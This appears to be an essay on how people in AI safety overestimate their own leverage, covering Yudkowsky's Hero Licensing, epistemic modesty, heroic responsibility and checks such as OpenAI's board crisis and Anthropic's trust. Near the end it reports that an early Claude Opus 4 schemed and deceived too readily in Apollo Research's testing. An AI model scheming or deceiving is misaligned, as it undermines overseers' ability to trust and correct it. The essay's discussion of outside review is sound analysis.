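She shouldn't make the exercise too demanding, though. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna and colleagues had people read about a historical conflict and list ways it could have turned out differently. Those who had to think of ten found it hard and became more convinced that the real outcome had been inevitable. Two or three strong objections are probably more useful than a long list, and struggling to think of a tenth shouldn't make her more confident.

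Training can have a lasting effect. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a computer game that gave players feedback on their biases reduced those biases by more than 30% at first and more than 20% two or three months later. In forecasting tournaments that Philip Tetlock helped run, less than an hour of training made people's predictions about world events 6% to 11% more accurate. These improvements are worthwhile but small compared with the errors in a leverage estimate, which can be off by a factor of a hundred. The participants were also answering questions that the experimenters could score.

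People can at least score written forecasts. One commenter on MacAskill's post remembered predicting a 10% yearly risk that FTX would collapse, but without customers losing their money. The commenter then checked an old log and found that the November 2021 forecast had covered customers' funds after all. They had lowered it to 5% the following March, eight months before the collapse.

The log corrected a false memory, but the forecast did little good at the time. The commenter had expected hacks and bad investments rather than fraud, and still lost some savings in the bankruptcy. They had told someone else about their worries, but that person later forgot most of them. A forecast is more likely to change what people do if they decide in advance how they will act on it, such as withdrawing their money if the risk goes above 5%.

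### Choosing the rules to suit

People can choose rules as selectively as they choose arguments. "Never let a preventable catastrophe happen" sounds as principled as "never deceive your funders", but it would permit almost anything, including a pivotal act. Rules that forbid a particular action are harder to abuse than rules that require a result. Even so, a researcher who promises never to lie can mislead funders by leaving things out, and an engineer who promises not to work on frontier AI can decide that their employer doesn't count because it is a few months behind the frontier.

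Buterin's own rule is open to a similar suspicion, because he made his fortune in cryptocurrency and gives up little by refusing to work for AI companies. Lewis would point out that this doesn't make him wrong.

The researcher can protect herself better by writing her rules before she has a plan to defend and showing them to people who would notice a breach. She could also delay any change to the rules by three months, which would give a clever argument time to lose its appeal but might stop her from doing the right thing in a real emergency. Rules can also conflict. If she has promised to keep a colleague's result secret and then learns that it is dangerous, she has to choose between keeping her word and warning others, and a galaxy-brained argument could sway that choice as easily as any other.

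People can also misuse Buterin's test by calling any long argument for a strange conclusion galaxy-brained. They could have dismissed Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction this way in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, one of the most respected physicists of the time, had just called hopes of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". But other physicists could test Szilard's idea, and within six years they had good evidence for it.

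## Whether warnings against grandiosity do more harm than good

A physicist who believed Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power had no reason to look for a chain reaction. Warnings against overestimating one's leverage can likewise discourage useful work in AI strategy. If a researcher accepts that hardly anyone is ever pivotal and gives up on a tool that would have worked, nobody will notice the loss, because there will be no failed project to examine.

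### The case for ambition

*Three intuitions about effective altruism* (2022) argues that, globally, there are no "adults in the room". Its author had hoped that serious people would step forward in a worldwide crisis, but nobody did when COVID-19 came. Even New Zealand, which handled the virus very well, looked after its own citizens and left the rest of the world to others. If advanced AI is like this, people who wait for someone better qualified to take charge may find that nobody does.

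In the talk *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a speaker who posts as kuhanj made a similar case to organisers of university effective altruism groups. The talk cites an estimate that for every person working on AI safety, 300 to 1,000 work on AI more broadly. kuhanj thinks the movement became too cautious because of FTX and now worries more about making mistakes than about missing opportunities.

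Ambition can also make sense for people who will almost certainly fail. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of solving a crucial problem. If they all try, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If each reasonably concludes that they will fail and does something else, nobody succeeds. The argument holds only if failed attempts do little damage.

Yudkowsky thinks fear stops many people from trying. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he describes someone who liked physics but planned to become a nurse because nursing was sure to work out. A would-be company founder thought it might take three months of practice to get ready for a programming interview, and Yudkowsky suggested trying one interview first. He estimates that 90% of the advice he gives in person on this subject is to aim higher. The people who ask him for advice may not be typical,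 but trying one interview takes so little time that his suggestion would be good even for someone unlikely to pass.

### A 10% chance or 0.1%

*Modest epistemology* is Yudkowsky's name for the view that one should rarely trust one's own reasoning over experts or base rates. He attacks it in *Hero Licensing* (2017), an imaginary dialogue set in 2010. His younger self has just started writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction meant to show readers what thinking rationally is like from the inside. A masked visitor from 2014 says it will get at least 15 million page views and more reviews than any of the other 500,000 or so Harry Potter stories on its website. The visitor adds that it will inspire a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad to attend MIRI's workshops.

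The younger Yudkowsky gives himself a 10% chance of doing at least that well. Pat Modesto, a fan-fiction enthusiast who speaks for the modest view, is horrified and says 0.1%.

Pat starts with the 500,000 stories and dismisses 99% of them as bad or uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. Pat thinks Yudkowsky might get into the top 500 if he tries hard, which gives him a 1 in 500 chance of coming first. Pat lowers this to 1 in 1,000 because other websites have better stories. Yudkowsky gets his figure by imagining bets. He would stake $1 on success to win $20, but he would be nervous about staking $4 on failure to win $1, so he settles on odds of about nine to one against.

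Both expect the story to fall short of this success, but they disagree about whether the attempt makes sense. If success would be worth 100 times the effort, the attempt's expected value is ten times the effort at a 10% chance of success, but only a tenth of the effort at a 0.1% chance.

The story did succeed, but this is weaker evidence for the 10% forecast than it appears. Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014 and revised it in 2017, so he composed both forecasts after he knew the result. The visitor admits that in 2010 he had not thought about any of Pat's questions. So there is no forecast from 2010 to score, only Yudkowsky's later belief about what he would have said.

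We would also need to know how many such projects he attempted. One success in ten attempts is about 39 times more likely if each had a 10% chance than if each had Pat's 0.1% chance. One success in 100 attempts is about 300 times more likely with Pat's figure, though neither figure would fit well. Yudkowsky probably made far fewer than 100 attempts on this scale, so the result still suggests that Pat was too pessimistic about him. It is much weaker evidence about anyone who takes courage from his example, because the fan-fiction authors whose high hopes came to nothing haven't written similar dialogues.

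The project was also unusually safe to be ambitious about. Yudkowsky wrote the story in his spare time, meant to give up if it didn't work, and would have harmed nobody by failing, so p₋ in the expression for leverage was close to zero. That makes his case for trying much stronger than a similar case for a secret AI project, even if both had a 10% chance of success.

### Choosing the comparison

Yudkowsky's main complaint about the outside view is that a critic can pick whichever group of similar cases predicts failure. Pat's figure does have this problem, because it compares Yudkowsky with other fan-fiction authors, few of whom started with thousands of blog readers as he did. Pat could have made a better outside-view estimate by accounting for that audience, without trusting Yudkowsky's feelings about the book.

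Hopeful people can also pick comparisons that favor their view. When Pat asks how much good stories with rational characters usually do, Yudkowsky thinks of novels by A. E. van Vogt and Robert Heinlein that he considers well done, and notes that they inspired him and many scientists. He chose these books partly because they had impressed him, so their record naturally looks good.

To avoid both errors, the researcher could list several comparison groups before looking up their success rates. These might include safety tools from small teams, tools that AI companies adopted from outsiders, and earlier projects by people with her experience. If the rates fall between 1% and 10%, she still has to use her judgement, but she would need strong evidence to claim a 60% chance of success.

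Pat also reminds Yudkowsky that "being wrong feels just like being right". Yudkowsky answers that people can say this just as easily to someone who is right, so it isn't evidence either way, and that they tend to remember it only when they want to doubt somebody else. He is correct, but the same reasoning shows that feeling right isn't evidence either. Pat's reminder is a good reason for the researcher to go back to the base rate if her 10% comes only from conviction, but it shouldn't change an estimate that comes from tests of the tool.

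To show that he isn't overconfident, Yudkowsky describes a test in which he gave ranges for ten quantities, trying to be 90% sure of each. Exactly one true value fell outside its range, which is a perfect score. But ten questions are too few to show much, since someone whose ranges were right only 70% of the time would still get at least nine right about 15% of the time. He also cites a finding that 88% of the people in one study were systematically overconfident, and argues that with practice he could match the other 12%. That is plausible for questions with known answers, but a person can't practise estimating their effect on human extinction.

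### Modesty and social rank

Yudkowsky suspects that much modesty serves to protect people's rank. In a dialogue he wrote, Pat thinks that making an important contribution to AI alignment would be easier than writing the leading Harry Potter story, because few people are working on alignment. Maude Stevens, a passer-by, finds this ridiculous. Pat knows the fan-fiction world and its prizes but doesn't think of alignment as prestigious, while Maude sees prestige in alignment but not in fan fiction. Each thinks Yudkowsky is unlikely to succeed in the field whose hierarchy they respect. He calls this demanding a "hero license", meaning proof that someone already has the rank that would entitle them to try.

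Maude keeps changing her reasons. She first says that plenty of researchers must already be working on alignment. When that looks false, she says that grantmakers must have decided it is a pseudo-problem, and then that they must be planning to fund it later. Any of these explanations, if true, would mean that respected people had not missed anything important.

Yudkowsky invented both critics, so they aren't evidence of how often modesty comes from a concern for rank, though many people in AI safety have met someone like Maude.

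The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired the book this dialogue supplements. A commenter on his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* complained that Yudkowsky looks for bad incentives in everyone except himself. Aaronson replied that many people think they alone are unbiased, and that the more interesting ones are right in at least a few cases. He added that one can often tell from the topic when they are likely to be right.

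According to Aaronson's summary, the book advises outsiders choosing a topic not to expect to win where many people are competing for something they all want, such as money. A blogger who thinks IBM's shares are mispriced, for example, is probably wrong. Outsiders have a better chance where bad incentives stop institutions from acting on what their own experts know. Yudkowsky's example is the Bank of Japan, whose outside critics were right to call its policy a mistake.

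This advice supports part of what Yudkowsky believed about himself in 2010. Academics had little incentive to study how to control an AI smarter than people, so he could reasonably conclude that the problem was neglected. But that wasn't evidence that he could solve it, and his plan to build Friendly AI failed. People in AI strategy have less reason to assume that a problem is neglected now that the field has grown.

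### Pride in self-doubt

The one-in-a-billion estimate came from the comments on *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, a 2010 post that defends the habit Yudkowsky distrusts. Its author, the graduate student multifoliaterose, believed in high school that God had chosen them to save the human race. The student argued that people will find a reason to reject any fact that lowers their self-image unless they can take some pride in having faced it.

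Yudkowsky had advised the opposite. He thought that someone who takes pride in admitting a bias may become reluctant to get rid of it, and that people should confess their flaws only if they can say what they plan to do about them.

The student and Yudkowsky both described real habits. A researcher can say at every meeting that she may be overestimating her leverage, feel wise for saying it, and leave the estimate at 10%. She would do better to take pride in the times she lowered it. The student's idea would then help her accept bad news, and Yudkowsky's would stop her from thinking the admission is enough.

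The student also knew the harm too much modesty can do. The student had assumed for years that confident people had thought their positions through, and so gave a lot of weight to views that deserved very little.

The post also shows how a warning can turn into a demand for a hero license. A commenter had inferred that Yudkowsky considered himself the most important person in history. The student invited him to deny it and took his silence as further confirmation. But people ignore such requests for many reasons, and Yudkowsky says that defending himself distracts him from his work. The student became much less sure of the accusation after someone pointed out an earlier post in which Yudkowsky had doubted his abilities. In 2014 the student added that their own post had been needlessly negative and that its criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.

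### How often confident outsiders are wrong

Gregory Lewis, who had warned about suspicious convergence, went much further than the student. His *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of anyone equally reliable. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They have equally good judgement and have heard all of each other's reasons. An outsider would average their figures to get 60%, and Adam and Beatrice have no better option. If Adam then raises his figure because the leaves look so convincing, he counts them twice, because he already considered them in reaching 80%.

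Lewis makes the good point that people who dismiss experts as biased must also show that they themselves are less biased or better informed. If ideology distorts economists' views, it probably distorts amateurs' views too, and the amateurs know less economics. He adds that most cranks can explain why the experts have failed to recognise them.

His case for modesty depends on how often confident outsiders turn out to be wrong. He believes mistaken mavericks greatly outnumber vindicated ones. Even the best contrarians he knows of resemble venture capitalists, whose bold guesses are right more often than chance would predict but are still usually wrong.

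Neither Lewis nor Yudkowsky counts cases. A fair count would have to list outsiders at the time they made their claims, because people later remember Szilard and forget the others. One reason to think most outsiders are wrong in fields with many competing theories is that they contradict each other. If ten people offer ten incompatible solutions to the same problem, at least nine are wrong.

Outsiders needn't give up because of a high failure rate. Lewis proposes keeping two probabilities, one based on one's own view of the evidence and another that also takes other people's views into account. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories but thinks that anyone made dictator should carry out the policy most economists favour. In the same way, the researcher could work on a tool she finds promising while telling her funder that it will probably fail. For a decision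 that could harm other people, she should use the second probability. That would allow writing a novel in one's spare time and doing most research, but not attempting a pivotal act.

Keeping the personal figure also protects the accuracy of the group's estimate. A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated people guessing a cow's weight in turn, each mixing their own impression with the average of earlier guesses. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer. If everyone after the first person gives 90% weight to the earlier average, the first guess still makes up about two-thirds of the average after 100 people, compared with 1% if nobody defers. Lewis therefore suggests that people usually report their personal figure in public and keep the modest one for their own decisions. *The problem of graceful deference* also raises the question of how people can defer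 without giving up their own responsibilities.

Modesty is also hard to apply when people disagree about who the experts are. In the early 1940s, most explosives experts would have said a bomb thousands of times more powerful was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. Lewis accepts that choosing between such groups requires some knowledge of the subject. AI strategy has the same problem, because AI researchers, economists and diplomats all know something relevant and none of them has managed a transition to advanced AI.

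Lewis thought the rationalist and effective altruist communities were too confident in disagreeing with outside experts but deferred too much to a few of their own leaders. If so, a general warning against grandiosity could backfire. A young researcher who learns to distrust her own judgement may adopt the judgement of a leader who is more overconfident than she is.

### Heroic responsibility

The idea of heroic responsibility comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Hermione is trying to stop bullying at school, and Harry tells her that her job isn't done when she has told a teacher, only when the other students are safe. If the bullying continues, he says, "it's always your fault", even if she followed the rules and someone else was in charge.

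The idea of heroic responsibility helps people resist the comfortable thought that a problem is somebody else's. If a safety tester at an AI company reports a dangerous flaw, hears nothing back and forgets about it, they have still done their assigned job. Heroic responsibility would mean asking again, and perhaps going to someone more senior.

kuhanj wants effective altruists to feel more of this responsibility. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied under the talk that he often thinks this way himself but wouldn't encourage it, because its record looks bad even without FTX. If 100 people each solved 1% of a problem, they would solve all of it. If each tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01%, then 99% of it remains. He also thought the idea leads people to cut corners, neglect dull but important work such as management, and talk themselves into bets. They may say that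 even a 1% chance would justify a plan when the real chance is one in a million.

kuhanj answered that people who take too little responsibility do more harm, though it is harder to see, and had never heard of anyone refusing a job because it wouldn't solve everything. But the two were partly talking about different people. Shah agreed that the wider world would be better if it thought more like effective altruists, and said his advice was for effective altruists only. kuhanj agreed that the idea can be dangerous for those who already put impact first.

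Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, thinks heroic responsibility, or an equivalent idea that people reached without reading Yudkowsky, is helping to drive the race to build superintelligence. Each company believes, or at least says, that it is justified because it is trying to save the world, and none of them has the public's consent. If a chief executive thinks the board is getting in the way of the mission, the idea also seems to entitle him to resist it, as Sam Altman did when OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023.

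Dai argues that if people could easily overcome their biases, it might be safe for everyone to feel responsible for the whole world. Because they can't, societies limit the damage with safeguards such as informed consent, boards and the separation of powers. By this reasoning, someone who feels answerable for the outcome has a reason to ignore a board or a judge when the stakes seem high enough. People who admire that attitude are in a weak position to criticise anyone else who acts on it.

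### Replies to Dai

One commenter replied that most of the powerful people in AI seek power, which is different from taking responsibility. In this commenter's view, responsible people stay with a problem for years, give up money and prestige when their ethics require it, and have little interest in power that doesn't help with the problem, while power-seekers change causes when the rewards move elsewhere. The commenter also distinguished constrained power, such as an engineer's control over one missile-warning system, from a billion dollars, which can buy many things and so attracts many people who want to manipulate its owner.

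The difference is real, but most of these signs take years to appear. Dai asked whether it would matter in the end if power corrupts most people whatever their intentions. The commenter didn't think it did, and pointed to James Watt, who changed the world by improving the steam engine, without seeking high office. But a company building frontier AI needs billions of dollars, so its leaders can't easily follow Watt's example.

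Another reply was that Yudkowsky never meant heroic responsibility to override morality. His fiction and essays often insist on firm moral limits, especially when the stakes are high, and one of his characters refuses to give up his principles even to avoid failure. On this reading, someone who starts an AI company to join a race they consider doomed has misunderstood the idea.

That is a fair defence of Yudkowsky, but a weaker defence of the idea as readers encounter it. The passage kuhanj quoted contains no such limits. Harry says that following the school rules is no excuse and that Hermione must do "whatever it takes". A reader has to find the limits elsewhere in a very long novel or in Yudkowsky's other writing, and an ambitious reader has little reason to look.

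A third commenter doubted that existing institutions do much to restrain AI companies, in which case weakening respect for those institutions would do little harm. The commenter suggested adding a rule to heroic responsibility that people should not do anything a major group would consider very harmful. Dai answered that nobody had tried this combination, and that it was irresponsible to damage an imperfect safeguard before showing that its replacement works.

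Dai's more general answer is that people shouldn't spread ideas that others will predictably misuse, just as they shouldn't build AI that others will predictably misuse. He pointed out that Yudkowsky, who wrote the passage about heroic responsibility, had also proposed building a Friendly AI to take over the world and make it safe. If even he misapplied the idea, Dai thought, its supporters should work out what went wrong before teaching it to others. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he similarly complains that early figures in AI safety said too little about the possibility that nobody would solve alignment in time without a long pause. He adds that some of them now favour a pause but haven't publicly examined their mistake.

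Predictable misuse counts against an idea but isn't decisive on its own, since people with bad aims can misuse rationality too, as another commenter noted. We would have to weigh the misuse against the good the idea does, and ask how much of the misuse would have happened without it. Dai's own wording makes this harder, because if AI companies reached an equivalent idea without Yudkowsky's help, they might have raced just as hard had he never written about it. Several founders did cite safety as a reason for starting their companies, so Dai has good grounds for saying that the idea can excuse a race, but he has given much less evidence that it caused one.

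### Telling the cases apart

Some of these disagreements would shrink if people could tell in advance whether their ambition was the useful kind. Yudkowsky thinks they often can, by studying the problem and practising on forecasts they can check. Dai thinks bias usually prevents it. A commenter replied to Dai that some people can act on a large scale in a healthy way and some can't, and that each person should try to find out which they are.

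How well people can do this affects whether warnings help, because a warning does good only if enough of the right people heed it. Suppose 100 people are considering ambitious plans. Twenty of the plans would each do 10 units of good, and the other 80 would each do some harm. The table shows the net effect of different warnings if each harmful plan does 1 unit of harm and if each does 5.

| Who heeds the warning | Good plans stopped | Harmful plans stopped | Net effect at 1 unit of harm | Net effect at 5 units of harm |
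|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 10 | 40 | −60 | +100 |
| Mainly people with harmful plans | 2 | 40 | +20 | +180 |
| Mainly people with good plans | 10 | 8 | −92 | −60 |

If people can't tell whether their own plans are good or harmful, a warning against grandiosity helps only when the plans do more harm than good overall. But if conscientious people worry about being grandiose while reckless people assume the warning is for somebody else, it does damage even if the harmful plans outweigh the good ones.

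A warning about a particular kind of plan is easier to target than a general warning against grandiosity. Commenters on kuhanj's talk discussed which historical figures to imitate, and several they named broke rules or defied the people around them. In 1962 Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo. Stanislav Petrov judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese diplomat, issued visas to Jewish refugees against his government's orders. Arkhipov and Petrov helped to prevent something irreversible, and Sugihara helped people who were desperate for his help, all without needing to be right about how to run the world.

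A pivotal act forces an irreversible change on billions of people, many of whom would object. A person can notice this without knowing whether they are biased. A warning about grandiosity will probably do more harm than good if the plan is cheap, easy to reverse and welcome to the people it affects, even if the person behind it is rather grandiose. The warning is worth giving, even to someone with excellent judgement, when failure would harm people who never agreed to the risk.

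The researcher's project lies somewhere between these cases, and she can get some evidence before committing two years to it. Lewis describes a bet, suggested by Pablo Stafforini, in which a believer and a sceptic agree to pay an expert to read the believer's work. If the expert moves clearly towards the believer's view, the sceptic pays the fee; otherwise the believer does. Szilard would probably have lost such a bet over Rutherford in 1933, but he would have lost only the fee and could still have kept looking for a chain reaction.

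## Boards, trusts and other institutional checks

The expert in Stafforini's bet could tell the researcher that her tool won't work, but the researcher could still pay the fee and carry on. Rules she sets for herself have the same weakness, because she decides when they apply. An institution can give the decision about whether to continue, or a veto over it, to someone who has nothing to gain from her project and doesn't share her view of her own importance.

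That person needs enough information to judge the plan and the power to enforce a refusal. Seven common checks differ considerably in how well they meet these two requirements.

| Check | Who holds it | What they can see | What they can stop | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent board | Directors with no job or shares in the company | Mostly what executives tell them | Almost anything, by dismissing the chief executive | Staff and investors refuse to accept the decision |
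| Trust that elects directors | Trustees | What the company and its directors tell them | Nothing directly, but they can replace directors | Trustees think like the founders, or act too late |
| Outside review | Testers and auditors | The models and documents the company gives them | Usually nothing | The company picks the reviewer |
| Funder's review | Grantmakers | Proposals, accounts and progress reports | The next payment | The funder shares the applicant's beliefs, or another funder pays |
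| Published forecast | Anyone who reads it | The prediction and the result | Nothing | The forecast is vague, or nobody acts on it |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, then regulators | The daily work | Nothing directly | Employees fear for their careers, or the danger breaks no law |
| Approval by several parties | Each party | Whatever the parties share | The action itself | The parties think alike, or someone acts without them |

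### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, but the non-profit's board kept control of it. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and that Altman had helped design the arrangement. A majority of the board could dismiss him at any time. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote.

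By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Helen Toner, who studied AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

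The board's decision was legally valid, but the company couldn't run without people who opposed the decision. Brockman resigned that day. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at around $86 billion. Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the firing. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

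The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the episode, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. It found that the old board had acted within its powers but had not investigated fully or given Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct did not require his removal.

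In a podcast that May, Toner said the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the review's distinction between trust and safety is less clear than it sounds, because directors who can't trust the chief executive also can't judge what he tells them about safety.

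Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, which he sent as a disappearing message because he feared a leak. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who later joined the calls for Altman's return. Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. He also said that in the days after the firing, the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI.

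The testimony helps explain the directors' distrust, but it also makes their preparation harder to defend. Vitalik Buterin has criticised the board for being a small, secretive group itself, and the record supports his criticism. A few people planned a drastic step in private, relied heavily on one colleague's evidence and asked no outsider to test it. A body meant to check one powerful person can therefore have the same fault it is supposed to guard against.

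Toner's defence was that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had suspected what was coming. That is plausible and justifies secrecy before the vote, but it doesn't explain why the directors had no detailed explanation ready for the staff afterwards. The directors had also overestimated their leverage. They controlled the vote, but their plan depended on decisions by employees and Microsoft, just as the researcher's plan depended on a company adopting her tool.

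### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. The plan had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. This is some of the clearest evidence that an institutional check has changed a major decision at an AI company, though public criticism and Musk's lawsuit were also pressuring OpenAI.

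Under the final agreement of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker points out that Altman or someone he designates still makes the first decision, after advice from an internal group.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which helps. But in November 2025 he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. If it never has, outsiders can't tell whether it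 had no reason to object or was afraid to.

The agreement may not be permanent either. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen it if its structure hindered a stock-market listing. Members of the public also cannot sue to enforce a company's mission, according to Variant's *AI Governance*. The court dismissed Musk's suit in 2026 because it was filed too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI's mission was binding.

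### Anthropic's trust and its founders' company

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. TIME reports that he said it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its structure, disagreed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

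Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November. The filing divides control between two bodies, each of which holds a single special share with no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has room for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public shareholders can't outvote either body. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders keep their share of the vote even if the company issues more stock or they give away nearly all of their own.

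Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, doesn't control it alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among ordinary shareholders. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the arrangement starts to wind down once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, and the company takes back the share after another 450 days. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so replacing them would take longer.

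The filing justifies the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This is a claim about leverage, since it implies that the mission would go worse in other hands. It could be true, since the founders have kept the company together for five years and outside shareholders might push harder for quick profits. Seven people are also less likely than one to act on a whim. But these seven all left OpenAI and built a company around shared beliefs, so they could easily share the same mistakes. Their 50.1% protects them from investors, who helped defeat OpenAI's board, but it doesn't protect anyone from the founders' own mistakes, so the trust has to provide that protection.

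### Could the trust overrule the founders?

Suppose all seven founders want to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. The trustees can't forbid it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, and *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) finds that they have no power to dismiss the chief executive directly. They would have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace them with people who agreed. Those directors could then outvote the other three, stop the release and, if necessary, dismiss Amodei.

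This takes time, and the trustees have to know about the release early enough. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement for release decisions to go to the board. The trust does get advance notice of some other actions, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable model among them.

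The trust can also lose its majority through neglect. When loops described the board in early October, one of the four seats the trustees were responsible for filling had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Amodei could break most ties, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted him while the seat stayed empty.

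Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about the technical danger. The four trustees in October were the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the economist Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation. Before Stubbs joined, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston observed that the trust seemed strong on foreign policy and economic disruption but weaker on the risk of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former trustee, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

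Trustees from outside the field may have to rely on Anthropic's staff to explain the evidence. But they have less reason to assume that Anthropic must stay at the frontier, an assumption many people in AI safety have built careers on. A trust with members from both inside and outside the field would be stronger than one with only one of these groups.

The founders have some influence over the people who check them. They helped choose the first trustees, and existing trustees choose later ones, so the founders' preferences could outlast their involvement. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the board's nominating committee under an exemption from the usual stock-exchange rules. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO* reports that she also chairs the board. But the board's safety and risk committee consisted of two outsiders at the time of the filing.

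Fortune reported in June that, under the rules in force before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end Anthropic's trust. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. That matters because OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023, when they had both shares and loyalty at stake. If Anthropic's founders threatened to leave and most of the staff followed, the trustees would face much the same choice as OpenAI's directors. Wei Dai's worry that heroic responsibility weakens boards applies to trusts too.

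The trust could probably overrule the founders if they were divided or if many employees shared the trustees' doubts. It would struggle if all seven founders were united and their staff were loyal, and founders in that position would also be the most likely to think themselves indispensable.

Ordinary companies provide some evidence that independent directors matter. In 1988 the economist Michael Weisbach found that American boards made up mostly of outsiders were more likely than boards of insiders to replace a chief executive after poor results. But those directors could see the results in profits and share prices. Anthropic's directors would have no comparable way to tell that the founders had misjudged their effect on humanity's future.

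### Reviewers, funders and forecasts

Outside reviewers can rarely stop an AI release, but they sometimes change one. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version, saying it had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so Apollo's advice may have made little difference. Also in 2025, US government testers found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

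Reviewers do better when the organisation under review doesn't choose or pay them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported on an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories responded by polluting less. The danger of an AI model is harder to measure than pollution, but AI companies still choose many of their own reviewers, who would have much the same motives as auditors hired by the factories they inspect.

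A funder has more power over a small project than a reviewer does, because it can refuse to pay. The researcher's funder could fund her for six months at a time and renew the grant only if she met an agreed target. The funder then wouldn't have to predict the whole project correctly at the start, which may be hard to do. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 scientists review 25 grant applications using the methods of the US National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers of the same application agreed no more than reviewers of different applications did. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so reviewers may be better at identifying very bad plans than at ranking good ones.

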